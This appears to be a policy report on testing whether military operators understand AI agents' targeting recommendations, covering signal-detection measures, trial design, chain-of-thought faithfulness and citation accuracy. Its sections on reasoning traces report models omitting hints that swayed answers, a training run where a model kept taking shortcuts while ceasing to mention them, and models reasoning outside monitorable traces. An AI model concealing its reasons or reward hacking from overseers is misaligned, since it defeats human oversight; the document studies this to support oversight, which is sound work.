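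Explaining something exposes gaps in understanding that self-ratings miss. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found in 2002 that people lowered their ratings of how well they understood everyday devices, such as zippers, after trying to explain them. Asking operators to explain recommendations may therefore improve the understanding it is meant to measure. An operator who explains every recommendation during a trial may do better there than back at headquarters, where nobody asks for an explanation.

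The main risk is that the operator only repeats the rationale. Hong and Roth had participants write down how they arrived at each prediction, a short written version of the same task. Many quoted a phrase from the model's explanation and applied it to the new question. Sometimes this worked, but in other cases people abandoned a correct prediction for a wrong one. One participant reasoned that because the explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, the model would judge police work dangerous. A listener would probably have accepted this as understanding.

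Scoring is also difficult. Participants in Lim and colleagues' experiment often disagreed about which step of a text mattered most, with alphas between 0.11 and 0.37. Examiners should therefore write down in advance which points a good account must contain, then ask a question that the rationale doesn't answer. In the warehouse example, they could ask when anyone last saw the earth banks.

### Pausing a simulation

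Mica Endsley introduced the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique in 1988. The tester stops a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks the operator what was happening, what it meant and what would have happened next. The tester can mark each answer right or wrong, which isn't possible with a self-rating.

Robotics researchers have used the method recently. In *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (2026), the display turned white at three points and participants answered three questions about the robot and three about their surroundings. *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025) describes a simulation that paused five times while 66 people supervised unmanned ground vehicles. Neither experiment used language-model explanations, but the method would transfer easily. The exercise would stop just after the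 analyst accepted the warehouse, and the analyst would then say how old the evidence about the earth banks was, which sources supported the recommendation and what a drone would probably see there now.

Blank screens make this partly a test of memory. An analyst who has forgotten the date of a report, but would have looked it up before signing, unfairly loses a point. Operators also learn from the questions what to check, so after one pause with a question about dates, everyone checks dates. Testers can limit this by varying the questions and pausing only a few times, but fewer pauses mean fewer answers from each operator.

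### Counting right and wrong decisions

A commander cares most about discrimination, the ability to accept right recommendations and reject wrong ones. An operator who understands recommendations better should discriminate better, but accuracy alone can hide a change in discrimination. Suppose an agent makes 100 recommendations, 80 of them right. One operator decides on all 100 without a rationale, and an equally skilled colleague decides on the same 100 with a rationale for each.

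| | Without rationale | With rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | 68 | 76 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 20) | 8 | 16 |
| Correct decisions | 68 + 12 = 80 | 76 + 4 = 80 |
| Reliance (share of all 100 accepted) | 76% | 92% |
| Sensitivity index d′ | 1.29 | 0.80 |

The operator with the rationale approves twice as many wrong targets as the other. Comparing only their accuracy would suggest that the rationale had no effect, because both operators make 80 correct decisions.

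The index in the last row comes from signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s, partly for radar. The theory supposes that every recommendation leaves the operator with some impression of how sound it is. Right recommendations tend to make a better impression than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap. If the impressions in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, and the operator accepts everything above some cutoff, then d′ (pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the centers of the two curves, in standard deviations. At a d′ of zero, the operator accepts wrong recommendations as readily as right ones. The formula is

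d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of right recommendations that the operator accepts and F the share of wrong ones. The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0, because half the curve lies below its center, and z(0.84) is about 1, because 84% of it lies below a point one standard deviation higher. In the example:

- Without the rationale: z(0.85) − z(0.40) = 1.04 − (−0.25) = 1.29
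- With the rationale: z(0.95) − z(0.80) = 1.64 − 0.84 = 0.80

The formula also separates two reasons for the extra mistakes. If the rationale had only made the operator more willing to accept recommendations, d′ would have stayed at 1.29, and an operator who accepted 95% of the right recommendations would have accepted about 13 of the 20 wrong ones. The operator actually accepted 16. So about five of the eight additional errors come from greater willingness to accept, and about three from a poorer ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

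The formula can't be used when an operator accepts every wrong recommendation or none, because z is then infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the total, as *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) does. If the bell curves seem doubtful, an alternative index called A′ doesn't assume them. It runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) applies it to explanations from recommender systems. In the example, A′ falls from 0.82 to 0.73, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the bell curves.

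Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat human oversight in general as a signal detection problem. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, used signal detection to model the acceptance of AI advice in ten existing datasets from medicine and other fields. When people initially disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Their d′, a measure of how well they distinguished right advice from wrong, was therefore only about 0.4.

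A low d′ doesn't show what an operator failed to understand, and an operator can score high without understanding the recommendations. For example, an officer who rejects every recommendation about one district because of an old grudge against the unit reporting from there may turn out to be right. Evaluators therefore need to use d′ alongside some of the other measures.

### A trial for military operators

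*Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) provides a good model for the comparison groups. Its 180 participants planned trajectories with an AI's advice. One group saw only the advice, a second also saw information about the task, a third saw the advice with a one-sentence explanation, and a fourth saw all three. The explanation always supported the advice, even when the advice was wrong, as an agent's rationale usually would. Participants who saw the task information were less prone to over-rely on the AI and better at saying when it was wrong. However, the data for two of the four groups came from earlier experiments, so differences between the rounds of recruitment could have affected the results.

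A military trial should randomly assign operators to five groups within a single experiment. The first would see only the agent's recommendations. The second would also see the rationale, the third would see the recommendations with the cited documents and search log but no rationale, and the fourth would see everything. The fifth would work from the documents alone, to show what operators can do unaided.

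The participants should be serving analysts, staff officers and commanders who do this work. Students and online workers are easier to recruit, but they have never had to approve a target and lack the habits that come from doing it. The test cases need known answers. At a training range, for example, the organizers know which buildings hold ammunition because they put it there.

The organizers should then plant faults separately in the rationales and in the sources. Some recommendations would be right but come with a flawed rationale, such as one that omits a date or cites a passage that doesn't support it. Others would be wrong but come with a rationale that matches its sources, because the fault is in a source. An operator who rejects a recommendation whenever its rationale looks flawed would reject right ones, and an operator who reads only the rationale would accept wrong ones.

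Tests should also vary the time limit. If operators reject most wrong recommendations when they have 15 minutes but accept them when they have 90 seconds, the rationale may be good enough for a planning staff but useless in a fast-moving targeting cell.

The main outcome would be the shares of right and wrong recommendations that each group accepts, along with d′. In a few cases the organizers would pause the exercise and ask operators what the recommendation was based on, what would reverse it and where the agent was likely to have gone wrong. They would also record which documents operators opened and how well they thought they understood. If the rationale raised only reliance and self-rated understanding, it would have increased trust without improving understanding. If the groups with documents did just as well without the rationale, it would have added little.

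Judging whether operators understand enough requires a standard as well as a comparison. Commanders and military lawyers would have to decide before the test how many wrong targets an operator may let through, because otherwise everyone could interpret the result as they liked.

Wrong recommendations have to be frequent, because each operator's F is calculated only from them. In the example of 100 recommendations, chance could easily have produced the fall in d′ from 1.29 to 0.80, because only 20 recommendations were wrong and the standard error of the difference is about 0.52. For an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of that size, each group would need to make roughly 900 decisions. That would take nine operators per group with 100 recommendations each, and more in practice because operators differ. If only five recommendations in 100 were wrong, the trial would need about three times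 as many decisions.

Operators who see a wrong recommendation every few minutes will probably be more alert than they would be with an agent that seldom fails, which makes the test less realistic. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people who searched simulated luggage images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. Researchers could measure how much this matters by adding a group that sees errors only rarely, with many more operators in it.

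### Who would run it

In the United States, the military services could run such a trial through the agencies that already test new equipment with ordinary troops. These agencies would need a common method, and the Responsible AI Division in the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office is an obvious candidate to set it. Officials there told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that the division's task was to speed up the adoption of AI by building trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring (GAO, *Artificial Intelligence*, October 14, 2026).

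The office's task of speeding up adoption by building trust is awkward for this purpose, because the office could see a rise in reliance from 76% to 92% as a success. The trial would have to be able to show that the rise was a problem.

The office had also filled only three of its ten authorized responsible-AI posts as of February 2026, according to GAO findings reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete. The working council that is meant to coordinate them did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. As of February, the department had reported 378 uses of AI.

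## Whether a written rationale states why the model answered as it did

An operator can understand every word of a rationale and still misunderstand the agent, because the stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the recommendation. Faithfulness is the degree to which stated reasons match what produced the model's output. A rationale can be true but unfaithful, for example if it cites earth banks that are really there, but the district's name in old strike reports decided the recommendation.

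### How a model writes its reasons

The model produces a rationale word by word, like any other text. Suppose the agent has just recommended the warehouse and must justify the recommendation. The words "earth banks" are very likely to follow "The building is surrounded by", because they appear in the imagery report and because people who argue that a building holds ammunition often mention such features.

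No step in this procedure looks up why the model made its recommendation. The model can reuse some intermediate results from its earlier calculations, so it may still have information about the real cause, and the rationale may be accurate. But a sentence about earth banks fits the text equally well whether the earth banks or the district's name decided the recommendation. Training does little to correct this, because developers can reward right answers and explanations that people like but can rarely check an explanation against the billions of multiplications behind an answer.

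Whether a text could have affected the recommendation also depends on when the model wrote it. A reasoning trace can affect the recommendation because the model writes the trace first and computes the recommendation from everything written so far. A summary of the trace may leave out the one remark that affected the recommendation. A justification written after the recommendation can't have affected it. The four sentences beside the warehouse could be a summary or a later justification, and the analyst can't tell which from the wording.

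Even a model's reasoning trace can be a justification for an answer it had already settled on, which *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls "post-hoc reasoning". If the agent's working notes open with the warehouse as the likely answer and then collect support for it, they may not have affected the final answer, even though they were written before it.

### Planting a hint

Researchers usually can't observe what caused an answer, so they supply a cause themselves and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an extra line, for instance that a professor thinks the answer is C, when C is wrong. If the model switches to C, the extra line very probably caused the change, and a faithful explanation would mention it.

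Turpin and colleagues established this kind of test in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they attributed answers to authority figures or arranged the examples' answers in a pattern. Both changed the models' answers on a set of hard reasoning tasks, but neither appeared in their written reasoning.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of hint on two newer models trained to write long traces. When a hint changed the answer, the trace acknowledged it 25% of the time for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Traces that left out the hint were longer than those that included it, so an operator can't assume that a long trace is complete.

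Young then tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and armed forces could run on their own closed networks. The test used 498 exam questions and 41,832 runs. The share of traces that acknowledged an effective hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this share better than its size did.

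Acknowledgment rates in the traces were lowest for hints about the model's own earlier answer (35.5%) and hints about someone's opinion (53.9%). Both have close equivalents in staff work. An officer may type that the colonel suspects the old warehouse, and a long session will contain the agent's earlier recommendations. If either one changes the result, the analyst may still get a rationale that mentions only trucks and earth banks.

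A written rationale can also omit helpful influences. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

These percentages are imprecise because they depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young classified the same 10,276 cases by three methods and got overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. A difference of a few points between two models therefore means little, but the difference between 40% and 90% is too large to dismiss. The hints are also artificial, and a trace that mentions the planted hint may omit other causes of the answer.

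### What the answer leaves out

An operator who sees only the final answer is worse off than these figures suggest. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared traces with final answers in 10,506 cases where the model had chosen the wrong option that the hint pointed to. Words related to the hint appeared in the trace but not the answer in 55.4% of cases, in both in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%. Someone reading the traces would have seen such words in about 88% of cases, compared with about 33% for someone reading only the answers.

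The warehouse rationale has the same defect, since it omits the remark in the working notes about the imagery report's age.

The share of cases in which only the trace mentioned the hint varied widely between models. It was 19.6% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7% for StepFun's Step-3.5-Flash. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, 93.0% of the traces contained a word related to the hint, but none of the 819 answers did.

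DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, whose traces did best in Young's other study, had a trace-only share of 92.5%, so at most 7.5% of its answers can have mentioned the hint. If a defense ministry chose this model for its faithful traces but showed operators only its answers, the operators would never see the traces that justified the choice.

Young's method is crude, however. A program searched both texts for words such as "professor", "metadata" and "leaked", so it would have missed a paraphrase. It also counted ordinary words like "source" and "pattern", which a trace of several thousand words may easily contain by chance.

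A trace can also mention a hint without acknowledging that it affected the answer. When the hint was a professor's opinion, more than 97% of the traces contained one of the keywords. In the other study, language models judged whether each trace acknowledged the hint, and 53.9% did when the hint was an opinion. So many traces probably mentioned the professor without making clear that the opinion had changed the answer, and the keyword search overstates how well traces explain answers. But even a mention of a colonel's opinion would help an analyst, who could then ask whether it should play any part in the assessment.

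Young suggests that the omissions, which need not involve any intent to deceive, come from training that rewards only the final answer. Mentioning a leaked answer key in the trace may help the model reach the rewarded answer, but mentioning it in the answer itself could look suspicious. Young did not test this hypothesis.

### Cutting the trace short or inserting an error

The hint test shows whether a text leaves out a known cause, while other tests show whether the text itself affected the answer. A researcher can take a ten-step trace, delete everything after the third step and make the model answer at once. If the answer is the same, the last seven steps didn't change it. The researcher can also alter a figure in the third step and let the model continue. If the model relied on its written steps, as a person does in long division, the wrong figure should lead to a wrong answer.

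Lanham and colleagues ran both tests on Claude models in 2023 and found that the written steps largely determined the answer on some tasks, while on others the model gave the same answer when the steps were damaged.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tried to explain this variation. They took questions that Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small Google model, had answered correctly, altered one step of the trace, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there. They did this more than 21,000 times.

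| Type of question | Model's usual accuracy | Altered traces that ended in a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Exam knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

On the easy math problems, the model nearly always continued as if the altered step were not there, but it followed the error far more often on the hard ones.

The comparison has a flaw, because Jia and Mu altered numbers in the math traces and inserted misleading sentences in the others, so they tested the effect of swapping the two. Misleading sentences in easy math produced wrong answers 6.5% of the time, while altered numbers in hard arithmetic did so 64.5% of the time. Difficulty therefore mattered much more than the type of alteration. A second small model behaved similarly. A third, which its developer had trained specifically to reason, followed fewer errors on all the tasks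 and showed a smaller difference between easy and hard ones. Current agents resemble the third model more, so the pattern may be weaker in them.

An agent's working text contains a lot of material that the agent did not write, such as search results and the output of other agents. Jia and Mu note that the errors they inserted resemble wrong information from these sources. The old description of the earth banks could enter the warehouse agent's notes this way. According to Jia and Mu's results, it would be more likely to affect the recommendation if the task was hard for the model.

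None of this establishes that a trace is accurate. Jia and Mu acknowledge that they measured whether the text constrains the answer, not whether it describes the calculation inside the model. A trace can also be accurate even if the model didn't need it to reach the answer. A model that recommended the warehouse because of the trucks might have done so without writing about them.

### Which steps made a difference

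An analyst reading several pages of a model's reasoning has to guess which steps mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how well a reader can do this. They stopped a model before a given step in a math solution, let it finish 50 times and counted how often it reached its original answer. Then they did the same from just after the step. They counted the step as consequential if it probably moved the share of runs reaching that answer by more than ten percentage points.

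In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the setup and should check again, but this had no effect on the answer. Later it wrote, in nearly the same words, that the error might be in the coordinates of one point. That step uncovered a wrong sign, and the chance of reaching the final answer rose from about 52% to about 94%. A person reading both lines would have little reason to treat them differently.

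The readers in this experiment were language models. The more capable ones picked out consequential steps better than a simple baseline, but scored well below the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Extra training helped a lot on solutions with wrong answers but only a little on those with right answers. Nobody has shown that officers would do equally badly. Officers are better than the model at judging which facts should matter in a targeting case, but they can't tell from that which facts affected its answer.

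The measure understates how much the steps in a trace matter. When the researchers removed a step, the model could write an equivalent one in its next attempt, so a necessary observation that the model makes in every run would score close to zero. The experiment identifies points where the text changes direction, and a sound argument may not have any.

### Judging a single trace

These rates describe models over many questions, but an operator has to judge a single trace. Shen and colleagues asked two specialists in model reasoning to label individual traces from four models. Of the 1,183 traces the specialists could agree on, they labeled 389 unfaithful, and 185 of those came with a correct answer.

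The answer was wrong 52% of the time when the trace was labeled unfaithful and 24% of the time when it was labeled faithful. An analyst who noticed a bad trace would therefore have good reason to look harder at the recommendation, but would still face a wrong answer in about a quarter of cases where the trace seemed fine.

These labels can't settle whether the traces were faithful, though. The specialists could not see inside the models, so they relied on visible signs such as skipped steps and one-sided selection of evidence. A trace with none of these signs would have passed even if it misstated why the model gave its answer. The labels probably better reflect how well a trace supports its answer, which may be why they predict errors. The specialists labeled more traces unfaithful in knowledge-heavy subjects, including biology, where automatic methods also had lower success at detecting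 unfaithfulness.

### When training removes the evidence

A developer who finds objectionable reasoning in a trace may be tempted to train it away. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe how Google did this by accident in a training run, when a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way of earning a high score without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that passes its tests but doesn't work.

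The model mentioned shortcuts less often in its reasoning but did not take fewer of them. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. If shortcuts themselves also became 26% more common, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common.

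This was one small run, and the model never became a product. But in a comparable Google run where the penalty no longer affected the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change in the first run. Google cites the episode to illustrate why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

Military customers could create a similar pressure without meaning to. Suppose operators rate the agent's recommendations and mark down those whose reasons mention old reports or weak matches. If the vendor trains the model on those ratings, it may learn to use better evidence or to stop mentioning such weaknesses. Either change would raise the ratings, so the vendor would have to check the sources behind the recommendations, as well as the text, to tell which had occurred.

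### Reasoning that never reaches the page

A reasoning trace can help only if the model does its reasoning there, and models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests leading models before release. In the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

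In one test, models had to solve math problems without writing out their working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes.

Developers are unlikely to give up the changes that cause this trend. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, found that models reason better without a trace when initial training has made them better at predicting text. Some architecture changes have the same effect. Better prediction is a main goal of initial training, so as models become more capable, they tend to need the trace less. Wang and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor through their traces, although they call their measurements imperfect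 proxies.

Researchers also looked at control, meaning how well a model can follow instructions about what its reasoning trace should contain or leave out. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models had little control. This was reassuring, since a model that can't shape its trace can't easily keep things out of it, but other findings have weakened that reassurance. Cheng points to results in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had strong control, which nobody had noticed because the test did not exist when the model came out. Wang and colleagues found in November that some common training methods can increase control.

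Developers may instead be able to use training to make traces more informative. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra training stage that rewards a model for writing traces that carry information about its output. They tried it on three models whose traces had become less informative, and the traces improved in all three. The method doesn't penalize particular content, so it avoids Google's mistake. It is unknown whether large developers will adopt it or whether it works on their biggest models.

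### Tasks that require written steps

The best defense of traces is that the hint tests pose a kind of question for which the model doesn't need them. It can copy an answer that a professor has suggested without writing out any reasoning, so the hint can affect the answer without appearing in the trace. But if the model can't solve a problem with 30 dependent steps without writing them down, the steps have to be in the trace, where a reader can follow them. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, argued in 2025 that traces can be informative even when they fail strict tests of faithfulness. Du and colleagues cite METR for the observation that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

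Both experiments from September 2026 support this. Jia and Mu found that errors in the trace carried through to the answer more often on hard tasks. Du and colleagues found that solutions to the hardest competition problems almost always contained at least one consequential step, while solutions to easier ones often had none. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) take a similar middle position in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They recommend monitoring traces alongside other safety methods, but accept that monitoring misses some misbehavior and that traces may not stay readable.

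Jia and Mu warn that even on hard tasks, an error in the trace may reach the answer before any monitor can intervene. This is a serious worry for an agent that acts by itself, but less so for decision support, where nothing happens until the operator accepts the recommendation. The operator can still find the error and reject the recommendation, but only with access to the trace and enough time to read it.

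How much the argument should reassure armed forces depends on which tasks they give to agents. Planning a supply convoy may well require written steps, because the agent has to match trucks to bridges with different weight limits, work out fuel for each leg and keep two columns from reaching the same crossing at once. If it does this in its trace, the numbers there probably determined the plan, and a logistics officer can check them. Ordinary planning software might still produce a better plan.

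The judgment about the warehouse is closer to the questions in the hint tests. It involves a few facts, and a current model could probably reach the conclusion without writing anything. The model can do the task without mentioning the colonel's opinion or the district's name in its notes. The judgment also draws on general knowledge of what ammunition stores look like, and Shen and colleagues found more unfaithful traces on knowledge-heavy questions. No one appears to have run these tests on targeting recommendations, so applying the results here is an inference from exams and puzzles. It is still safer to assume that they apply, particularly as models become able to do more without notes.

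Searching is the only part of the warehouse task that the model can't do internally, so the log records its searches regardless of what it writes. Complicated cases leave longer records than simple ones because the model has to search many times and base each search on the last.

The people who set up the system also affect how much reasoning there is to read. Google Cloud's documentation describes a setting for how much a Gemini model reasons before it answers, with levels from minimal to high for some models. The minimal level keeps the reasoning as short as possible. A headquarters that wants quick answers might choose it, and the agent would still produce smooth four-sentence rationales, but an operator would have almost no underlying reasoning to inspect.

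In the warehouse case, the analyst should treat the trace, if there is one, as a list of things to check. The remark about the imagery report's age is useful even if it did not influence the recommendation, because the analyst can check the date. To find out whether the age affected the recommendation, someone would have to change the date and run the agent again.

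## What source citations let an operator check

An analyst can open a cited document, read its date and judge it like any other report, without knowing anything about language models. This is the main argument for citations, and it is strong as long as the operator knows which faults reading the document can reveal.

### How an answer gets its citations

Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) describe an assistant for Brazilian Air Force image analysts that answers questions from technical manuals without an internet connection. Software cuts the manuals into overlapping passages and stores each one with its document title and page number. When an analyst asks a question, a search tool picks the 20 passages closest to it in meaning. A slower program then compares each passage with the question, and at most five are added to the language model's prompt. The model is instructed to use only these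 passages and name its sources.

In this design the model cites sources as it writes. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with systems that write the answer first and then search for documents to match it. Citations found in that later search can't reflect how the model reached its answer. Citations written along with the answer may reflect it but aren't guaranteed to, and the two kinds of citation look the same on the operator's screen.

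### Four questions about a source

Suppose the warehouse's owners leveled the earth banks last year. Suppose also that a tester removes the old imagery report from the archive, runs the agent 20 times, and finds that it almost never recommends the building.

| Question | How to find out | The imagery report |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Open it | Yes |
| Does it support the sentence? | Read the passage | Yes, apart from the present tense |
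| Did the model use it? | Remove it and run the agent again | Yes |
| Is it true and current? | Check the date, then look at the building | No, the banks are gone |

The report is real, describes earth banks and drove the recommendation, but the recommendation no longer has its best evidence. The analyst could have suspected this from the report's date, but would have needed a new photograph to confirm it.

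A report can also be retracted or revised after an agent's software has indexed it. In February 2026 the CIA (2026) announced that its director had ordered 19 intelligence products retracted or substantively revised, after a review of reports from the past decade. An agent searching an old copy of the archive could still cite one of them. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, has had standards for recalled products since 2020, according to ODNI's *Intelligence Community Policy Memorandums*, but someone still has to remove the old copy from the agent's index. The Brazilian assistant sensibly discards its stored search results whenever a manual changes, but this doesn't correct answers that analysts have already received.

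### Citation precision and recall

Researchers usually score citations on precision and recall. Precision is the share of citations whose source supports the attached statement. Recall is the share of statements that need a source and have one that supports them, out of all statements that need a source.

Suppose the agent writes a longer report on the district with ten factual statements. Eight have one citation each, and six of those citations support their statements. Precision is 6/8, or 75%, and recall is 6/10, or 60%. If the agent deleted the other two citations, precision would rise to 100% while recall stayed at 60%, and the reader would have no more evidence than before.

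All three citations in the warehouse rationale support their sentences, so its precision is 100%. Its recall depends on whether the uncited fourth sentence, which concludes that the building is an active ammunition store, needs a source. If it does, recall is 75%. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, gives an uncited factual claim zero but exempts a sentence that only sums up claims already cited. Under that exemption, the rationale could get a perfect score on both measures without citing a source for the conclusion that would put the building on a target list.

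### How often the source supports the claim

In the most detailed recent measurement, *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write cited reports answering research questions. Software then fetched each cited page, and another language model judged whether the page supported the claim.

For each of the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on topic. The pages supported the claims much less often, from 39% of claims for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.4 had almost no broken links, and 94% of the pages it cited were on topic, but they supported fewer than half of its claims. An operator who only glances at the title of a cited document would therefore miss most of the faulty citations.

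Open-weight models did worse. OSS-120B produced a properly cited report for only 40% of the questions, and its sources supported 24% of the claims.

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many times two models could use their tools. The table gives the share of claims that the cited page supported.

| Tool uses allowed | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
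| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

Longer investigations give an operator more logged searches to inspect, but this evidence suggests that their citations are less reliable. Onweller and colleagues suspect that the models mix up facts when they must combine too many passages.

The scores are probably too harsh. The judge failed claims that the page didn't mention or left uncertain, as well as those it contradicted. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to every uncited sentence before it, including some that the citation may not have been meant to support. Other tests have produced higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark, DeepResearch Bench, in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. Onweller and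 colleagues took some of their questions from that benchmark, so much of the gap probably comes from differences in the systems tested and the scoring rules. In a third benchmark, built from users' requests to the search company Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

None of these tests used a classified archive, and newer models may do better. But if each citation has a 77% chance of supporting its sentence, and the errors are independent, there is only a 46% chance that all three warehouse citations do, so an operator would still have a lot to check.

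### Citations added to an answer already reached

A source can support a sentence that the model would have written without it. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. The model already has an answer and then cites a passage that seems to match. To detect this, they copied a few words of a model's answer into a passage it had not cited, ran the model again and checked whether the citation moved to that passage. They concluded that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

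In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about Ledger. They then added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article was still available.

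This happened with 14% to 15% of the cited statements on two sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, 9% on a third set and 3% on a set drawn from other web pages. Three search agents that developers had built from the same model by rewarding correct final answers did no better, and one did slightly worse. This isn't surprising, since the reward didn't depend on the citations.

The 57% figure is hard to compare with these because the original experiment used a much larger model and did not measure how often the model would have cited the altered passage anyway. Khan and Bhuyan did measure this, and it made a large difference in one version of the test. In that version, the model seemed to follow the planted words 79% to 90% of the time, but only because the experiment had chosen passages that the answer already cited elsewhere. Their figures are also open to dispute, because once the four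 words are in the cartoon summary, that passage does contain part of the answer, and a model told to cite its passages could be said to have followed its instructions.

For the decision about the warehouse, whether a cited source supports the model's claim matters more than whether the model relied on that source, because a recent photograph of earth banks is evidence regardless of why the model cited it.

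### The American sourcing directive

American intelligence agencies had citation rules long before language-model agents existed. Intelligence Community Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires a numbered endnote whenever a specific judgment depends on a source. The endnote gives the document's originator, date and classification, and an identifier precise enough to find it. Analysts should also describe, preferably in the main text, anything about the source's quality that bears on the judgment, such as its age, whether its information is still current and whether an enemy may have planted it.

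The Federation of American Scientists' list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still has the January 22, 2015 version of the directive. ODNI's archived official list, also titled *Intelligence Community Directives*, includes the same directive under a notice that all such policies are under review.

An analyst who followed the directive would have written that the building had earth banks three years ago. A reader has to open the agent's citation to find that date. ODNI's *Source Citations* sets out a machine-readable format for sourcing information, so better software could fix much of this by copying the date from the document's record and displaying it next to the sentence, without the model having to write it.

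The directive may not apply to the warehouse recommendation, though. It covers types of finished product that the intelligence agencies designate, and a note on a targeting screen is not obviously one of them. It also lets an agency issue a product without full sourcing in a crisis, or in time-sensitive or unit-level military operations, if the agency adds the missing information within 30 days. That information could arrive weeks after the strike on the warehouse.

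### Reports that share an origin

An agent might cite three reports of a resupply point, each from a different agency, that all rely on the same informant. An operator could open all three, find that each supports the agent's claim, and still greatly overestimate the strength of the evidence.

Suppose the analyst first thinks the building is as likely as not to hold ammunition, and that a report like this is four times as likely to appear if it does as if it doesn't. One report raises the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Three independent reports would raise them to 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, which is over 98%. If the second and third reports merely repeat the informant, the probability stays at 80%.

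Under Directive 206, analysts are to cite the most original usable source and are strongly encouraged to summarize which sources meaningfully corroborate each other and which conflict. Software does not do this by default. The Brazilian assistant removes duplicate passages by comparing a digital fingerprint of each text, which catches exact copies but misses a report that rephrases another. In Khan and Bhuyan's experiment, four shared words were sometimes enough to move a citation. This suggests that in an archive where reports borrow each other's sentences, a model could easily cite a late copy instead of the original.

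### Summaries written by machines

The third warehouse citation leads to a summary of intercepted messages. If a language model wrote that summary, an analyst who opens it is still reading a model's text and has to find the original messages to see the evidence.

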